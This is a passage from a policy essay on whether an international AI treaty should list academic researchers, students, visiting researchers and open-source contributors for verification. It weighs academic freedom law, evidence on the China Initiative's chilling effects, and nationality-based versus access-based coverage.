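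A rule based on knowledge would need a boundary much harder to draw than a 100-gram threshold. Scher estimates that the number of relevant people is between thousands, if only technical staff at frontier companies count, and tens of millions, if all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies do. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. Even that is several times the 3,500 names that UN inspectors had gathered for Iraq's chemical and biological programmes, and those people had at least worked for a known set of weapons projects.

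## Academic freedom and the burdens of being listed

Nearly everyone on a personnel list of tens of thousands of names would be doing lawful work. University researchers could object to the list on grounds of academic freedom. Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose what they study, teach it and publish what they find, subject to the judgement of other scholars but without interference from governments, sponsors or employers.

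Academic freedom overlaps with free speech but is narrower. Everyone has free speech, which covers most opinions, however badly argued. Academic freedom belongs to people doing scholarly work and comes with professional standards. A physics department can refuse to promote someone whose calculations are wrong, but the government may not punish that person for publishing them. A volunteer who writes training code at home has free speech but, in the usual sense, no academic freedom.

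University autonomy, the right of an institution to run its own affairs, is distinct from academic freedom. A university that agreed to hand over its researchers' names would be using its autonomy, but might reduce their academic freedom. If a treaty body placed an auditor in a university, that would intrude on the university's autonomy even if every professor's work continued unchanged.

### The protection in international law

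The main legal protection is Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, which requires states to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the covenant binds only one of the two countries that would lead the MIRI coalition.

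The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, explained the article in *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). In the committee's view, scientific freedom includes protection from undue influence on a researcher's judgement, a say in the aims and methods of research, cooperation with colleagues at home and abroad, and sharing results with the public wherever possible. The committee extends the right to take part in science to "citizen science", so people without university posts have a claim too. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that a general comment does not bind states.

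The committee accepts that governments may limit the right, on these conditions:

1. The law must set out the limit.
2. The limit must promote "the general welfare in a democratic society".
3. It must be compatible with the nature of the right. The committee takes this to mean that the limit leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate. If several measures would work, the government must choose the least restrictive, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit.

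Any limit on the content of research carries "a strict burden of justification". The committee also presumes that states may not take backward steps, such as creating barriers to scientific education or reducing international collaboration. A state that takes such a step in exceptional circumstances must show that it is necessary and end it when the need has passed.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers on 13 November 2017, replacing a 1974 text (UNESCO, 2025). It places open communication of results "at the very heart of the scientific process". UNESCO allows restrictions on publishing but asks governments to keep them to a minimum. The recommendation does not have the force of law, as IYBSSD, the organisers of an international year of basic science, acknowledge.

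Under these standards, the justification a government needs depends on what it requires of a covered person. To put a professor's name on a register, it would have to show only that the register was lawful and proportionate, because registration does not affect the content of her research. Forbidding her to publish would need the strict justification, as a limit on content.

### The argument against listing academics

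Opponents of listing academics could argue as follows.

1. Listing burdens academic research.
2. The burden deters researchers from lawful work.
3. A treaty body could get the same assurance by less intrusive means.
4. Governments should not limit academic freedom in a way that deters lawful work if less intrusive means would do as well.
5. Therefore states should not list academics.

The fourth premise follows from the committee's test, and most governments would accept it in principle. The other premises are factual claims whose truth depends on whether the treaty only names a researcher, requires her to answer inspectors' questions, or bars her from publishing.

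### What the China Initiative did to researchers

The best evidence on deterrence comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Prosecutors charged some academics, often with failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 defendants in the whole programme, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, separately investigated scientists' foreign ties.

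In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. The survey had no comparison group of other scientists, and frightened people may have been more likely to reply. It also measured intentions, which people do not always carry out.

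Ruixue Jia and colleagues tracked the publications of more than 100,000 American life scientists before and after the NIH investigations began. They compared scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries, which helps to separate the effect of the investigations from anything that affected all international research. The group with collaborators in China fell behind, more clearly in citations than in the number of papers.

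Robert Flynn and colleagues used a similar design with CVs and publication records in a 2024 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Anti-Chinese sentiment appeared to reduce the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent. Because the period began two years before the China Initiative, these estimates reflect worsening relations in general, and no one can say precisely how much the prosecutions contributed.

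A personnel list should be less frightening than the China Initiative, because being listed does not send anyone to prison and a list based on skills would cover researchers of every nationality. But most of the grant-holders in Xie's survey who wanted to avoid federal money said they feared making mistakes in forms and disclosures. Any list with reporting duties and penalties would raise the same fear, and the fear would be stronger among researchers from China if American officials chose them for interviews more often than their colleagues.

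A rough calculation suggests that paperwork would be the smaller burden of listing. If states listed 30,000 academics and each spent an hour a year on the paperwork, the total would equal the time of 15 full-time researchers working 2,000 hours a year. If listing also reduced their output by the 2 to 6 percent that Flynn and colleagues found, the loss would equal the work of 600 to 1,800 researchers. That range is probably far too high for a bare register, because the percentages come from a much harsher setting. But even a tenth of the lower figure would be four times the loss from paperwork. Drafters should therefore worry more about what researchers think will happen to them if they make a mistake on the form than about its length.

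### Following researchers after they leave

American universities have already fought a proposal to keep track of individual researchers. Section 218 of the House version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026 would have barred the principal investigators (lead scientists) of covered Pentagon-funded research from working for "foreign entities of concern" for three years after leaving their projects. Their former universities would have had to certify compliance.

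In a letter to the armed services committees on 3 November 2025, the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities and the Association of American Universities (APLU and AAU, 2025) objected that universities have no legal authority to track former employees and could not check whether what those people reported was true. They added that nobody expects such certificates from other employers, including defence contractors. They asked Congress to require universities instead to give departing researchers an exit briefing on their duties to protect national security.

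The American Council on Education followed with a letter dated 18 November on behalf of 18 associations (AAVMC 2025). The letter also opposed the SAFE Research Act, a separate part of the House bill, which would have made universities certify individual researchers' compliance for five years after a federally funded project ended. The associations predicted "a chilling effect" on researchers' desire to work with Chinese partners or Chinese graduate students. They cited no measurements of this effect, but the studies of the China Initiative make it plausible.

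*House Passes FY26 NDAA* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that the House passed the final bill by 312 to 112 on 10 December 2025 without the SAFE Research Act or the other provisions the two associations had opposed. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) confirms that negotiators cut the three-year bar on principal investigators. A similar House proposal had failed a year earlier, according to *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (AAU, 2024).

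The amendment Mayer Brown described, with its "covered researchers" and reports to the Commerce Department, resembles section 218 but differs in several ways from the associations' account of that section.

| | Section 218, as the associations describe it | SAFE Research Act, section 1739 | Amendment described by Mayer Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Principal investigators on covered defence research | Researchers on federally funded projects | Principal investigators and team members on Pentagon research related to export-controlled items |
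| Main duty | No work for foreign entities of concern; university certifies | University certifies compliance with the act | University tracks former staff and reports work for such entities |
| Duration | Three years after employment | Five years after the project | A set period |

These are probably separate proposals, since one would ban principal investigators from certain jobs and the other would require reporting the jobs of a whole team. But Mayer Brown gives no section number and calls its text a draft amendment, so it could be an earlier or later version of section 218.

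The associations supported the existing bar on Pentagon funding for work with blacklisted foreign institutions, and Congress extended it. A university can follow that rule by checking its current projects against a published list of institutions. The proposals the associations opposed would have made universities responsible for former employees.

This objection is weaker against an AI treaty that puts the duty on the state. A tax authority or social security agency usually knows who employs a person, at least inside the country, and a researcher can report a new job herself. But the dispute shows that drafters should not expect universities to track researchers. The less intrusive alternative, an exit briefing, would serve one purpose of a personnel list by telling a researcher which work is forbidden, but it would not help an inspector find out where she had gone.

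### Being named, and what governments could do with the names

The main danger of being named is that a list collects largely public information in one official place and marks the people on it as important to national security. A government could use it in ways the treaty's drafters never intended.

China already limits the movements of some AI experts. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings on return. The following month *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner was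 holding their passports.

Both reports rest on anonymous sources and mainly concern people in companies. The restrictions also came about without a treaty, so a government does not need a personnel list to keep its experts at home. A list could still extend the practice and make it easier to defend. Officials could give the names to border police, cover university staff they had previously overlooked, and describe the travel checks as compliance with an international agreement. The committee counts cooperation with foreign colleagues as part of the freedom of research, so using a verification list this way would restrict that freedom.

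Foreign governments could misuse the names too. In March 2007 the UN Security Council listed Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, an Iranian physicist and university professor, requiring states to freeze his assets because of his links to Iran's nuclear programme. He survived a bomb attack in Tehran in November 2010, and Israel killed him in June 2025. Iranian officials have accused UN bodies of exposing their scientists. But Majid Shahriari, another professor, died in a similar attack on the same day in 2010 and had never been on the Council's list, so the attackers evidently had other sources. AI researchers are not in comparable danger today, but MIRI's draft allows countries to escalate beyond sanctions against a project that threatens to build superintelligence, and the project's staff would then be obvious targets.

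Under Article IX of the draft, the technical body compiles what it learns from interviews and job monitoring into reports for the Executive Council, "keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible". Article X, however, requires the body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A listed researcher in Brazil might therefore have privacy from the public and most governments, but not from the two governments most likely to recruit or pressure her.

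The draft protects whistleblowers and training data better than it protects researchers' names and interview notes. States and the technical body may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and an unauthorised disclosure violates the agreement. Inspectors may examine training data only under supervision, with logs and safeguards against copying. Scher and colleagues could extend both rules to researchers' names and interview notes without changing how the treaty works. They would also need to say whether these protections override the duty to pass on everything, which already seems to conflict with the protection of whistleblowers.

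The drafters admit that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They reply that the present course is worse, since one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. This reply may justify a treaty, but it does not show that the treaty should list academics. If company lists and chip inspections were enough, a treaty that left academics out could prevent the same concentration of power.

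In his later paper, Scher warns more plainly that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use the verification mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. He adds that well-meaning officials could also damage unrestricted research by implementing the rules poorly. He considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive but says some other mechanisms would need extremely careful design.

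For ordinary academics, reading the published literature would do much of what a list would do, and it is less intrusive. An inspector can learn who works on optimizers from a conference programme. Publications are a poor way to notice that a researcher has left, because papers often appear many months after the work and she may seem active long after she has gone. The availability of a less intrusive method is therefore a strong argument against listing everyone who publishes on machine learning, but a weaker one against listing the few whose sudden absence would matter.

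### Interviews

An interview takes longer than a form, but still not much time. If each of the 30,000 academics gave up half a day a year, the total would equal the working time of about 60 full-time researchers. The greater burden is being questioned by American and Chinese officials, as the MIRI paper proposes. A professor in California who was born in China might fear for her parents there, and an American observer in the room could not protect them afterward.

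Article IX does not settle whether she could refuse, or whether officials could use her answers for other purposes. If she mentioned an undeclared Chinese grant, American prosecutors might use that against her. Letting investigators use interviews only to check compliance with the treaty would remove some of this fear, as would a right to bring a lawyer. Scher's version is helpfully narrower than the treaty text. He wants interviews to find out whether a researcher did restricted work after the restrictions took effect, so a professor would not have to account for her whole career.

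Scher also includes lie detection in his catalogue, but notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools. He thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. For a large academic list, this would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 30 of the 30,000 were secretly breaking the rules, and that a test caught 80 percent of liars while wrongly flagging 10 percent of honest people. It would flag 24 violators and 2,997 innocent researchers. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would have broken the rules, and the rest would have good reason to leave the field.

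Less intrusive methods would work fairly well. Inspectors could read papers first and interview only people whose work or movements raised questions, much as nuclear inspectors visit a university to resolve an inconsistency. Whistleblower channels would let researchers volunteer information. Neither would replace interviews entirely, because a secret project produces no papers and its members may never come forward. But interviews prompted by specific evidence place no burden on the thousands of academics who raise no questions.

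### The ban on teaching, supervising and publishing

The heaviest restriction in the MIRI draft does not depend on a list. Under Article VIII, states must not "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and the forbidden forms of help include supervising, teaching, publishing and facilitating collaboration. The drafters explain that they named so many forms to cover projects split between countries, such as a company in one country whose employee in another operates chips in a third, but the wording also covers the everyday work of a university.

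Consider three things a professor might do:

- She lectures on the transformer. This is probably allowed, because the narrower Article VIII concerns improvements to training methods, and the transformer is long established. The text has no cut-off date that would make this certain.
- She leads a seminar on a new paper from a country outside the agreement, which describes a prohibited method. The ban on sharing seems to forbid this, even though her students can read the paper online.
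- She supervises a thesis on a new optimizer that unexpectedly saves 90 percent of the computation. Nobody intended to do prohibited research, so the result would be what the draft calls an inadvertent discovery. States must set up secure channels for reporting and containing these.

In the last case, the student could lose her thesis through no fault of her own. The draft has no provision for her degree or for compensation. A university could examine the thesis in private and award the degree, but she could not show the thesis to a future employer.

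Scher and colleagues point to the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The courts have never fully tested this rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it. A ban on publishing AI methods would face the same practical problem if anyone independently found and posted a banned method. Finding an AI method with eight chips is much easier than working out a bomb design.

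The draft also leaves the meaning of "prohibited" to a committee, the technical body's Research Controls division. Each state sends a representative to the division, which classifies research as controlled or prohibited, interprets those categories and can propose changes to them. Critics could fairly object that a researcher cannot know from the treaty which work is illegal, and that the division would face pressure from governments and companies with a stake in its decisions. For example, a state could try to have a subject prohibited because a rival's universities lead in it.

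The drafters would reply that AI methods change too quickly for a fixed list, and that American officials already draw such lines for nuclear secrets. Researchers could ask the division for a ruling, and either leading power could veto a proposal aimed at itself. These answers are reasonable for the two leading powers, but other states have no veto, and Article VIII gives researchers no appeal. The body's director can also move the boundary alone for thirty days, so an experiment that was lawful one day could be forbidden the next. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's condition that the law set out any limit. Drafters could fix much of this by publishing every ruling, allowing time to wind down a project, and not punishing work done before a change.

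Vague rules deter more when penalties are heavy. The MIRI drafters think penalties may need to be severe, and Scher considers prison sentences plausible. He guesses, informally, that illegality would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. For prohibited research, that reduction is the purpose of the treaty. But the student whose optimizer saves 10 percent, which is probably legal, might also choose another subject if a committee could later decide that the saving was large enough to make her work prohibited.

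The argument from less intrusive means fails here, at least for the largest advances, because inspectors who read a paper after publication are too late to contain the method. Review before publication is milder than a ban, and Scher suggests that automated screening could make it quick, but to keep a method that saves 90 percent from spreading, the review would have to block publication. Under the committee's strict burden of justification, governments would then have to show that the method is dangerous enough to justify blocking it, which they could not do for the small efficiency gains in most papers.

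### The case for a confidential list

Supporters of listing can accept most of these objections and still defend a register of names. Governments already ask more of scientists in other dangerous fields. Biologists who work with anthrax, for example, undergo FBI checks. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. If the danger is anywhere near that, filling out an annual form is a small burden.

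This reasoning needs one correction, because the committee's test weighs a measure's burden against the benefit of that measure alone. The relevant figure is how much listing academics would reduce the danger beyond what chip inspections and a list of company staff would achieve. If a treaty cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, listing professors might contribute almost nothing to that reduction. Still, a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh a great many hours of paperwork. The register is therefore easy to justify if it does any good and the names are kept from being misused, so that the burden is little more than paperwork.

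Each state could hold its own list and deposit a sealed copy with the treaty body, encrypted entry by entry. If an inspector asked about a particular author, the state would unlock that entry, and the inspector could check that nobody had altered it since the deposit. Inspectors could test the list by asking about people whose papers they had read, and they would never see the names of the thousands they had no reason to ask about. They could not scan the whole list for people who had moved, so each state would also have to report how many entries had changed.

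Sealing the list protects researchers from foreign governments but not from their own. In a country with independent courts, the law could forbid officials to use the list for travel bans, immigration decisions or prosecutions unrelated to the treaty, and a researcher could sue if they did. In a country without such courts, the same law would offer little protection, and researchers would be both more exposed to misuse and less able to complain. A treaty could allow them to complain directly to the international body and count misuse of the list as a violation, as the MIRI draft does for retaliation against whistleblowers. Governments that already restrict their researchers' travel might refuse to sign on those terms.

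## Students and visiting researchers

A state drawing up a personnel list of academics would probably start from university records, which show who is enrolled, who is employed and under what title. These records are poor evidence of what a person knows. A few students have done work that every frontier developer now uses, while many computer science professors have never trained a large model. When a researcher moves between countries, both states might list them, or each might leave it to the other.

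### Two students at AI companies

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the transformer paper, has eight authors, six of them with Google email addresses. Aidan Gomez has a University of Toronto address and, according to a note, did the work at Google Brain, one of the company's AI groups. He was a student intern there, although the paper uses neither word.

"Attention Is All You Need" describes its authors' contributions as equal, and credits Gomez and Łukasz Kaiser with "countless long days" spent designing and writing the software that replaced the group's earlier code. The new software improved the results and greatly sped up the research. The eighth author, Illia Polosukhin, is listed with a personal email address and no employer, with a note that he did the work while at Google Research. A list compiled from the main affiliations would have placed Gomez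 only in Toronto and given no institution for Polosukhin.

Interns did even more of the work on a model from DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems. Zhihong Shao, the first author, lists both DeepSeek and Tsinghua University as affiliations and, according to a note in the paper, did the work while interning at the company. Three of the four core contributors named in the paper were interns, Shao and two people from Peking University.

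Their paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning used after pretraining. The method it adapts trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how well the main model will do, and the training program favours answers that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the critic, which saves memory and computation. Instead, the main model writes several answers to the same question, and the program scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then makes answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

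Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If one answer in four is right, it gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three in four are right, each right answer gets only +0.58, so a success counts for more on a question the model usually fails. In the original experiments, GRPO raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

Less than a year later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, identifies GRPO as the algorithm behind it. DeepSeek first applied the method directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model, rewarding results that a program could check, such as a correct final answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the finished model also went through a later round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful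 and less harmful. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a later analysis of the method, lists all three interns as authors in its citation of the R1 paper.

These cases are weaker evidence for listing university students than they appear. Gomez and Shao did the work inside companies, so a list of company personnel would have included both if it counted interns. Drafters could ensure this by defining company personnel as everyone who works on the company's models, whatever their contract or main institution. That definition would still miss students who invent methods at their universities. FlashAttention and DPO came from university groups, where doctoral students usually do much of the work.

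### The other students, and how quickly they leave

Most students never do anything comparable. A student on a machine-learning course trains small networks and learns how a transformer works, which textbooks already cover. Many doctoral students in the field apply existing models to medical images, robots or old manuscripts without changing how anyone trains a frontier model.

In a hypothetical department, 600 students take machine-learning courses. Sixty of them are doctoral students, and six of those work on training methods for language models. If the state listed all 600, it would collect 99 irrelevant names for every relevant one. Listing only the doctoral students would cut the 99 to nine, but it would leave out an undergraduate who spent the summer at an AI company.

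Students also turn over much faster than professors. If a state listed 10,000 doctoral students and a doctorate took five years, about 2,000 would leave and 2,000 would join each year, or nearly 80 changes to the list each week. Almost all the leavers would take ordinary jobs. If ten a year joined a secret project, inspectors would have to look into about 200 departures for each one they found. If the state followed every graduate for three years, it would have to track another 6,000 people.

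An internship can start and end between two updates of a personnel list. Under the nuclear protocol, states update their declarations by 15 May each year, so on the same timetable an intern who worked from June to August would never be listed. The MIRI draft has states update their chip registers every 90 days, and even that schedule could miss a twelve-week internship, which lasts 84 days. It would work better for the company to report each intern on the day it gives them access to unpublished work. The university wouldn't have to report anything.

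Entries could also expire. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a three-year-old training recipe needs 27 times as much computation as a current one to get the same result. A former intern who knows only the old recipe would be of limited use to a secret project. Practical skills, such as keeping a large run going when chips fail, probably stay useful for longer. The MIRI draft sets no time limit on "previously worked", so drafters would have to add one.

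### Who would declare a visitor

The MIRI draft does not settle which state would be responsible for a researcher who moves. For example, a computer scientist with a permanent post at the University of São Paulo might spend a year at ETH Zurich. In this section, Brazil is her home state because her permanent employer is there, and Switzerland is her host state, though she might be a citizen of neither.

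| Who declares her | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland only | Swiss officials can find out what she is doing and arrange an interview | She may be on no list while she is moving |
| Brazil only | She has one stable entry | Brazil may not know what she works on in Zurich, and nobody declares her if Brazil has not joined the agreement |
| Both | Each state's entry is a check on the other's | The total counts her twice |

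In the first row, she could be on no list for eleven months of a twelve-month visit if Brazil removed her when she left in June and Switzerland added newcomers only in its annual return the following May.

Double counting would cause problems if each state deposited a sealed list and reported only the number of changes, because inspectors couldn't read the names. Suppose Switzerland lists 500 people and Brazil 300, and 20 people hold posts in both countries. The two lists have 800 entries but cover 780 people. If those 20 give up their Swiss posts, the Swiss total falls by 20 although nobody has disappeared. More seriously, Brazil could move 20 people into a secret project and claim that they now worked only in Zurich. Inspectors would have to open the Swiss entries to check.

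A treaty could handle visiting researchers in a similar way to nerve agent samples under the chemical weapons rules, where both governments must normally give notice before a sample crosses a border. The home state could keep a researcher's entry and mark her as away, while the host state adds a temporary entry with the same personal code. The treaty body would count only the home entry. Many researchers already have a permanent identifier from the organisation ORCID, but these identifiers are public, so anyone who saw them on the list could look up the names. A sealed list would need secret codes that the two states agreed on.

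People with two permanent posts have no obvious home state. Drafters could assign each person to the country where he or she spends more working days, as some tax rules do. If both posts are in the same country, as Shao's company and university were in China, its government can merge the entries. Gomez was a student in Canada working for an American company. A home-state rule would have made Canada responsible for him, even though the University of Toronto had no particular reason to know what he was doing at Google.

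Short visits usually shouldn't have to be reported. Reporting a professor's two-week lecture trip, for example, would take more effort than it was worth. A treaty could ignore stays under 60 days, but it should add up the days over a year, or someone could make four 50-day visits without being reported. It would also need to require reports on shorter stays by visitors who are given access to an unreleased model or an unpublished recipe, since someone could learn a recipe in a week.

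In a remote collaboration nobody crosses a border. A student in Nairobi might run experiments on computers at a centre in Finland. Kenyan officials would see little of this work, but the Finnish centre would have her account details and a record of every job she ran. Finland is therefore better placed to report her, at least if her jobs are large. If she only discusses ideas with Finnish colleagues by video call, neither government has anything useful to report until they publish.

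A paid consultancy may matter more than a year abroad, and it is easier to overlook. A professor who consults for a company one day a week keeps her office, title and teaching, but gains access to the company's training methods. Her university may know that she consults for the company, but a confidentiality agreement probably stops her from saying more. The company, which knows what it has shown her, could report her to its own government as if she were staff, and that government could tell her home state.

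### The licence letter of June 2026

A government could also base coverage on citizenship, and the United States briefly did something close to this in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Since US law treats some disclosures to foreigners inside the country as exports, the order applied to a student on a visa in Boston as well as to a customer in Berlin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order also applied to the company's foreign employees.

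According to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate users by nationality. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen showed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June a second letter, quoted by Reddie, removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention Fable 5. A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls on both models. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the department cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and coordinate with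 the government on releases, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Customers regained Fable 5 from 1 July. An article in the National Law Review later that month describes Mythos 5 as still limited to approved American institutions.

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Mythos 5, even if they had helped to build it. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he warned that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

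The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the release of technology, such as source code, whereas a customer who questions a model sees only its answer. The essay makes an exception for employees who work directly with a model's weights. Even under export law, then, the stronger case for control depended on what a person could access.

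### Nationality and access

The American definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No court has tested the charges, and OpenAI has found no sign that he improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data. He is a Saudi citizen but has been a permanent resident since 2020, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. A rule like the one in the June letter would therefore not have covered him, although he worked inside a frontier company, while the June rule did apply to any foreign student who used Fable 5 to check an essay.

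Some proposals since then have focused on nationality. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Humans First, an American advocacy group, called foreign nationals at AI companies a security concern and wanted more federal oversight. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in *The Information* that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff from frontier models at American companies, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. A presidential memorandum from the week before the Anthropic letter was milder, and included help with staff vetting among the ways security agencies could assist willing companies.

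The Just Security article proposes checks that increase with access:

- For most foreign employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether their names appear on government lists.
- For those who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities, it would also look at travel, business and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- For the few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards, it would carry out the deepest checks and keep repeating them.

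This scheme still applies only to foreign staff, but its tiers would work for anyone and would spare many people a deep investigation. The article cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. Many of them are citizens or permanent residents, so a smaller share counts as foreign under the export rules.

Access is a better basis than nationality for a treaty's personnel list. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so it makes some sense to base them on citizenship. Under a treaty that limits everyone, there is no such reason to exempt a country's own citizens, and a state running a secret project would probably staff it mostly with them. If the United States and China each listed only foreigners, each would leave out the people the other most wanted to know about. Listing by nationality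 would also revive the fears that the China Initiative caused among researchers of Chinese origin.

Listing people by their access also has weaknesses. Under the American rules on dangerous pathogens, a student needs clearance only while he can reach the pathogen. But someone who has read a company's training recipe still remembers it after losing access, so people would have to stay on the list for some time afterwards. The list could also miss a student who develops a better method on eight university chips, because he may never have had access to anything secret.

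### One student in five situations

Suppose the student with the new optimizer is an Indian citizen doing her doctorate in the United States. In her first year she takes catalogue courses, trains tiny networks and experiments with an open-weight model. Everything she uses is public, so an access rule would not cover her yet. A nationality rule would, even though inspectors would gain nothing from having her name on the list.

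She then develops the optimizer with her supervisor and posts the paper and code. She still has no access to unpublished frontier work, so a rule based on access would not cover her, although inspectors could probably interview her under Article IX of the MIRI draft. If the optimizer saved 90 percent of the computation instead of 10, then until they posted it, she and her supervisor would be the only people who knew a method every developer wanted, but her enrolment record would be the same.

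The following summer an AI company in California hires her for twelve weeks to try the optimizer on an unreleased model. She reads internal notes on data and training settings, so the company should report her on her first day. Her university may record only that she is away. If the government sent the company a letter like that of June 2026, she would lose access to the model that evening, while an American intern would keep access.

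Next she spends six months in Zurich. The United States is her home state because she is enrolled there, and it keeps the entry it made during her internship. Switzerland adds a temporary entry if she runs large training jobs on the Alps supercomputer, but not if she only attends seminars and writes a theory paper. India has no role even though she is a citizen, and it would have no easy way of knowing what she was doing.

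After graduating, she could take a job analysing scans at a hospital, and her entry could expire a few years later. Instead she returns to the company as an engineer and helps run training on thousands of chips. The company reports her as staff, and the American authorities merge this report with the entry from her internship. She now has the skills that a secret project would most need. A few years later she becomes a permanent resident. A rule based on the American definition of a foreign person would then stop covering her, although she would have more access than ever.

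## Open-source contributors and authors of scaling papers

A company or university can report a student because it has her name in its records. Someone who posts a training method from home may have no employer, and her government may know only her username on a public website. Influential scaling papers list their authors, who are therefore easy to identify, but a paper from several years ago is weak evidence of what a researcher can do today. Inspectors would learn of both groups through their publications, so drafters have to decide whether publishing something useful is a good reason to put a person on a personnel list.

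### Four kinds of open-source contributor

People use "open source" for several kinds of project, and the contributors differ mainly in whether anyone could report them.

| Contributor | Example | Who could report them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of a company that releases weights | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | The company |
| Member of a non-profit laboratory | Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI | The laboratory, for paid staff |
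| Maintainer of shared software | PyTorch | Usually an employer, which may not develop AI models |
| Unpaid or pseudonymous contributor | Entrants in public training contests | Only the contributor |

Companies that release weights need no special rule. A list of company personnel would already cover the staff of firms such as Moonshot AI in Beijing, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

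Non-profit laboratories would escape a rule that mentioned only companies. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trains its own language models and publishes the weights, data and code. It has a payroll, so drafters could cover its staff by writing "developer" instead of "company". EleutherAI, whose models the Stanford group used to test DPO, would be harder to cover. It began in 2020 as a chat server for volunteers, and people without contracts still contribute to its research.

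Maintainers look after software that other people build on, such as PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use to train models. Most of PyTorch's thousands of contributors fixed a bug or added a small feature, but the few who write the code that divides a model among chips have skills close to those of the Apertus engineers. Most of those few work for large technology companies, which could report them.

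Nobody could report unpaid contributors, and some don't use their real names. The recommended citation for one public training contest lists nine people, two of whom appear only as social media handles. That contest produced an optimizer that developers have used to train several of the largest open-weight models.

### Muon

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, introduced the optimizer Muon there in October 2024 and cut the record time by about a quarter. He explained it in a blog post rather than a paper. *Optimizing LLM Pre-Training* says he was an independent researcher at the time. He has since joined OpenAI.

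AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a grid and adjusts them together. Any grid of changes is a combination of separate directions, each with its own strength. Jordan saw that a few directions were usually much stronger than the rest. Muon brings all the strengths close to the same value, and he suspects this helps because the weak directions matter for learning too.

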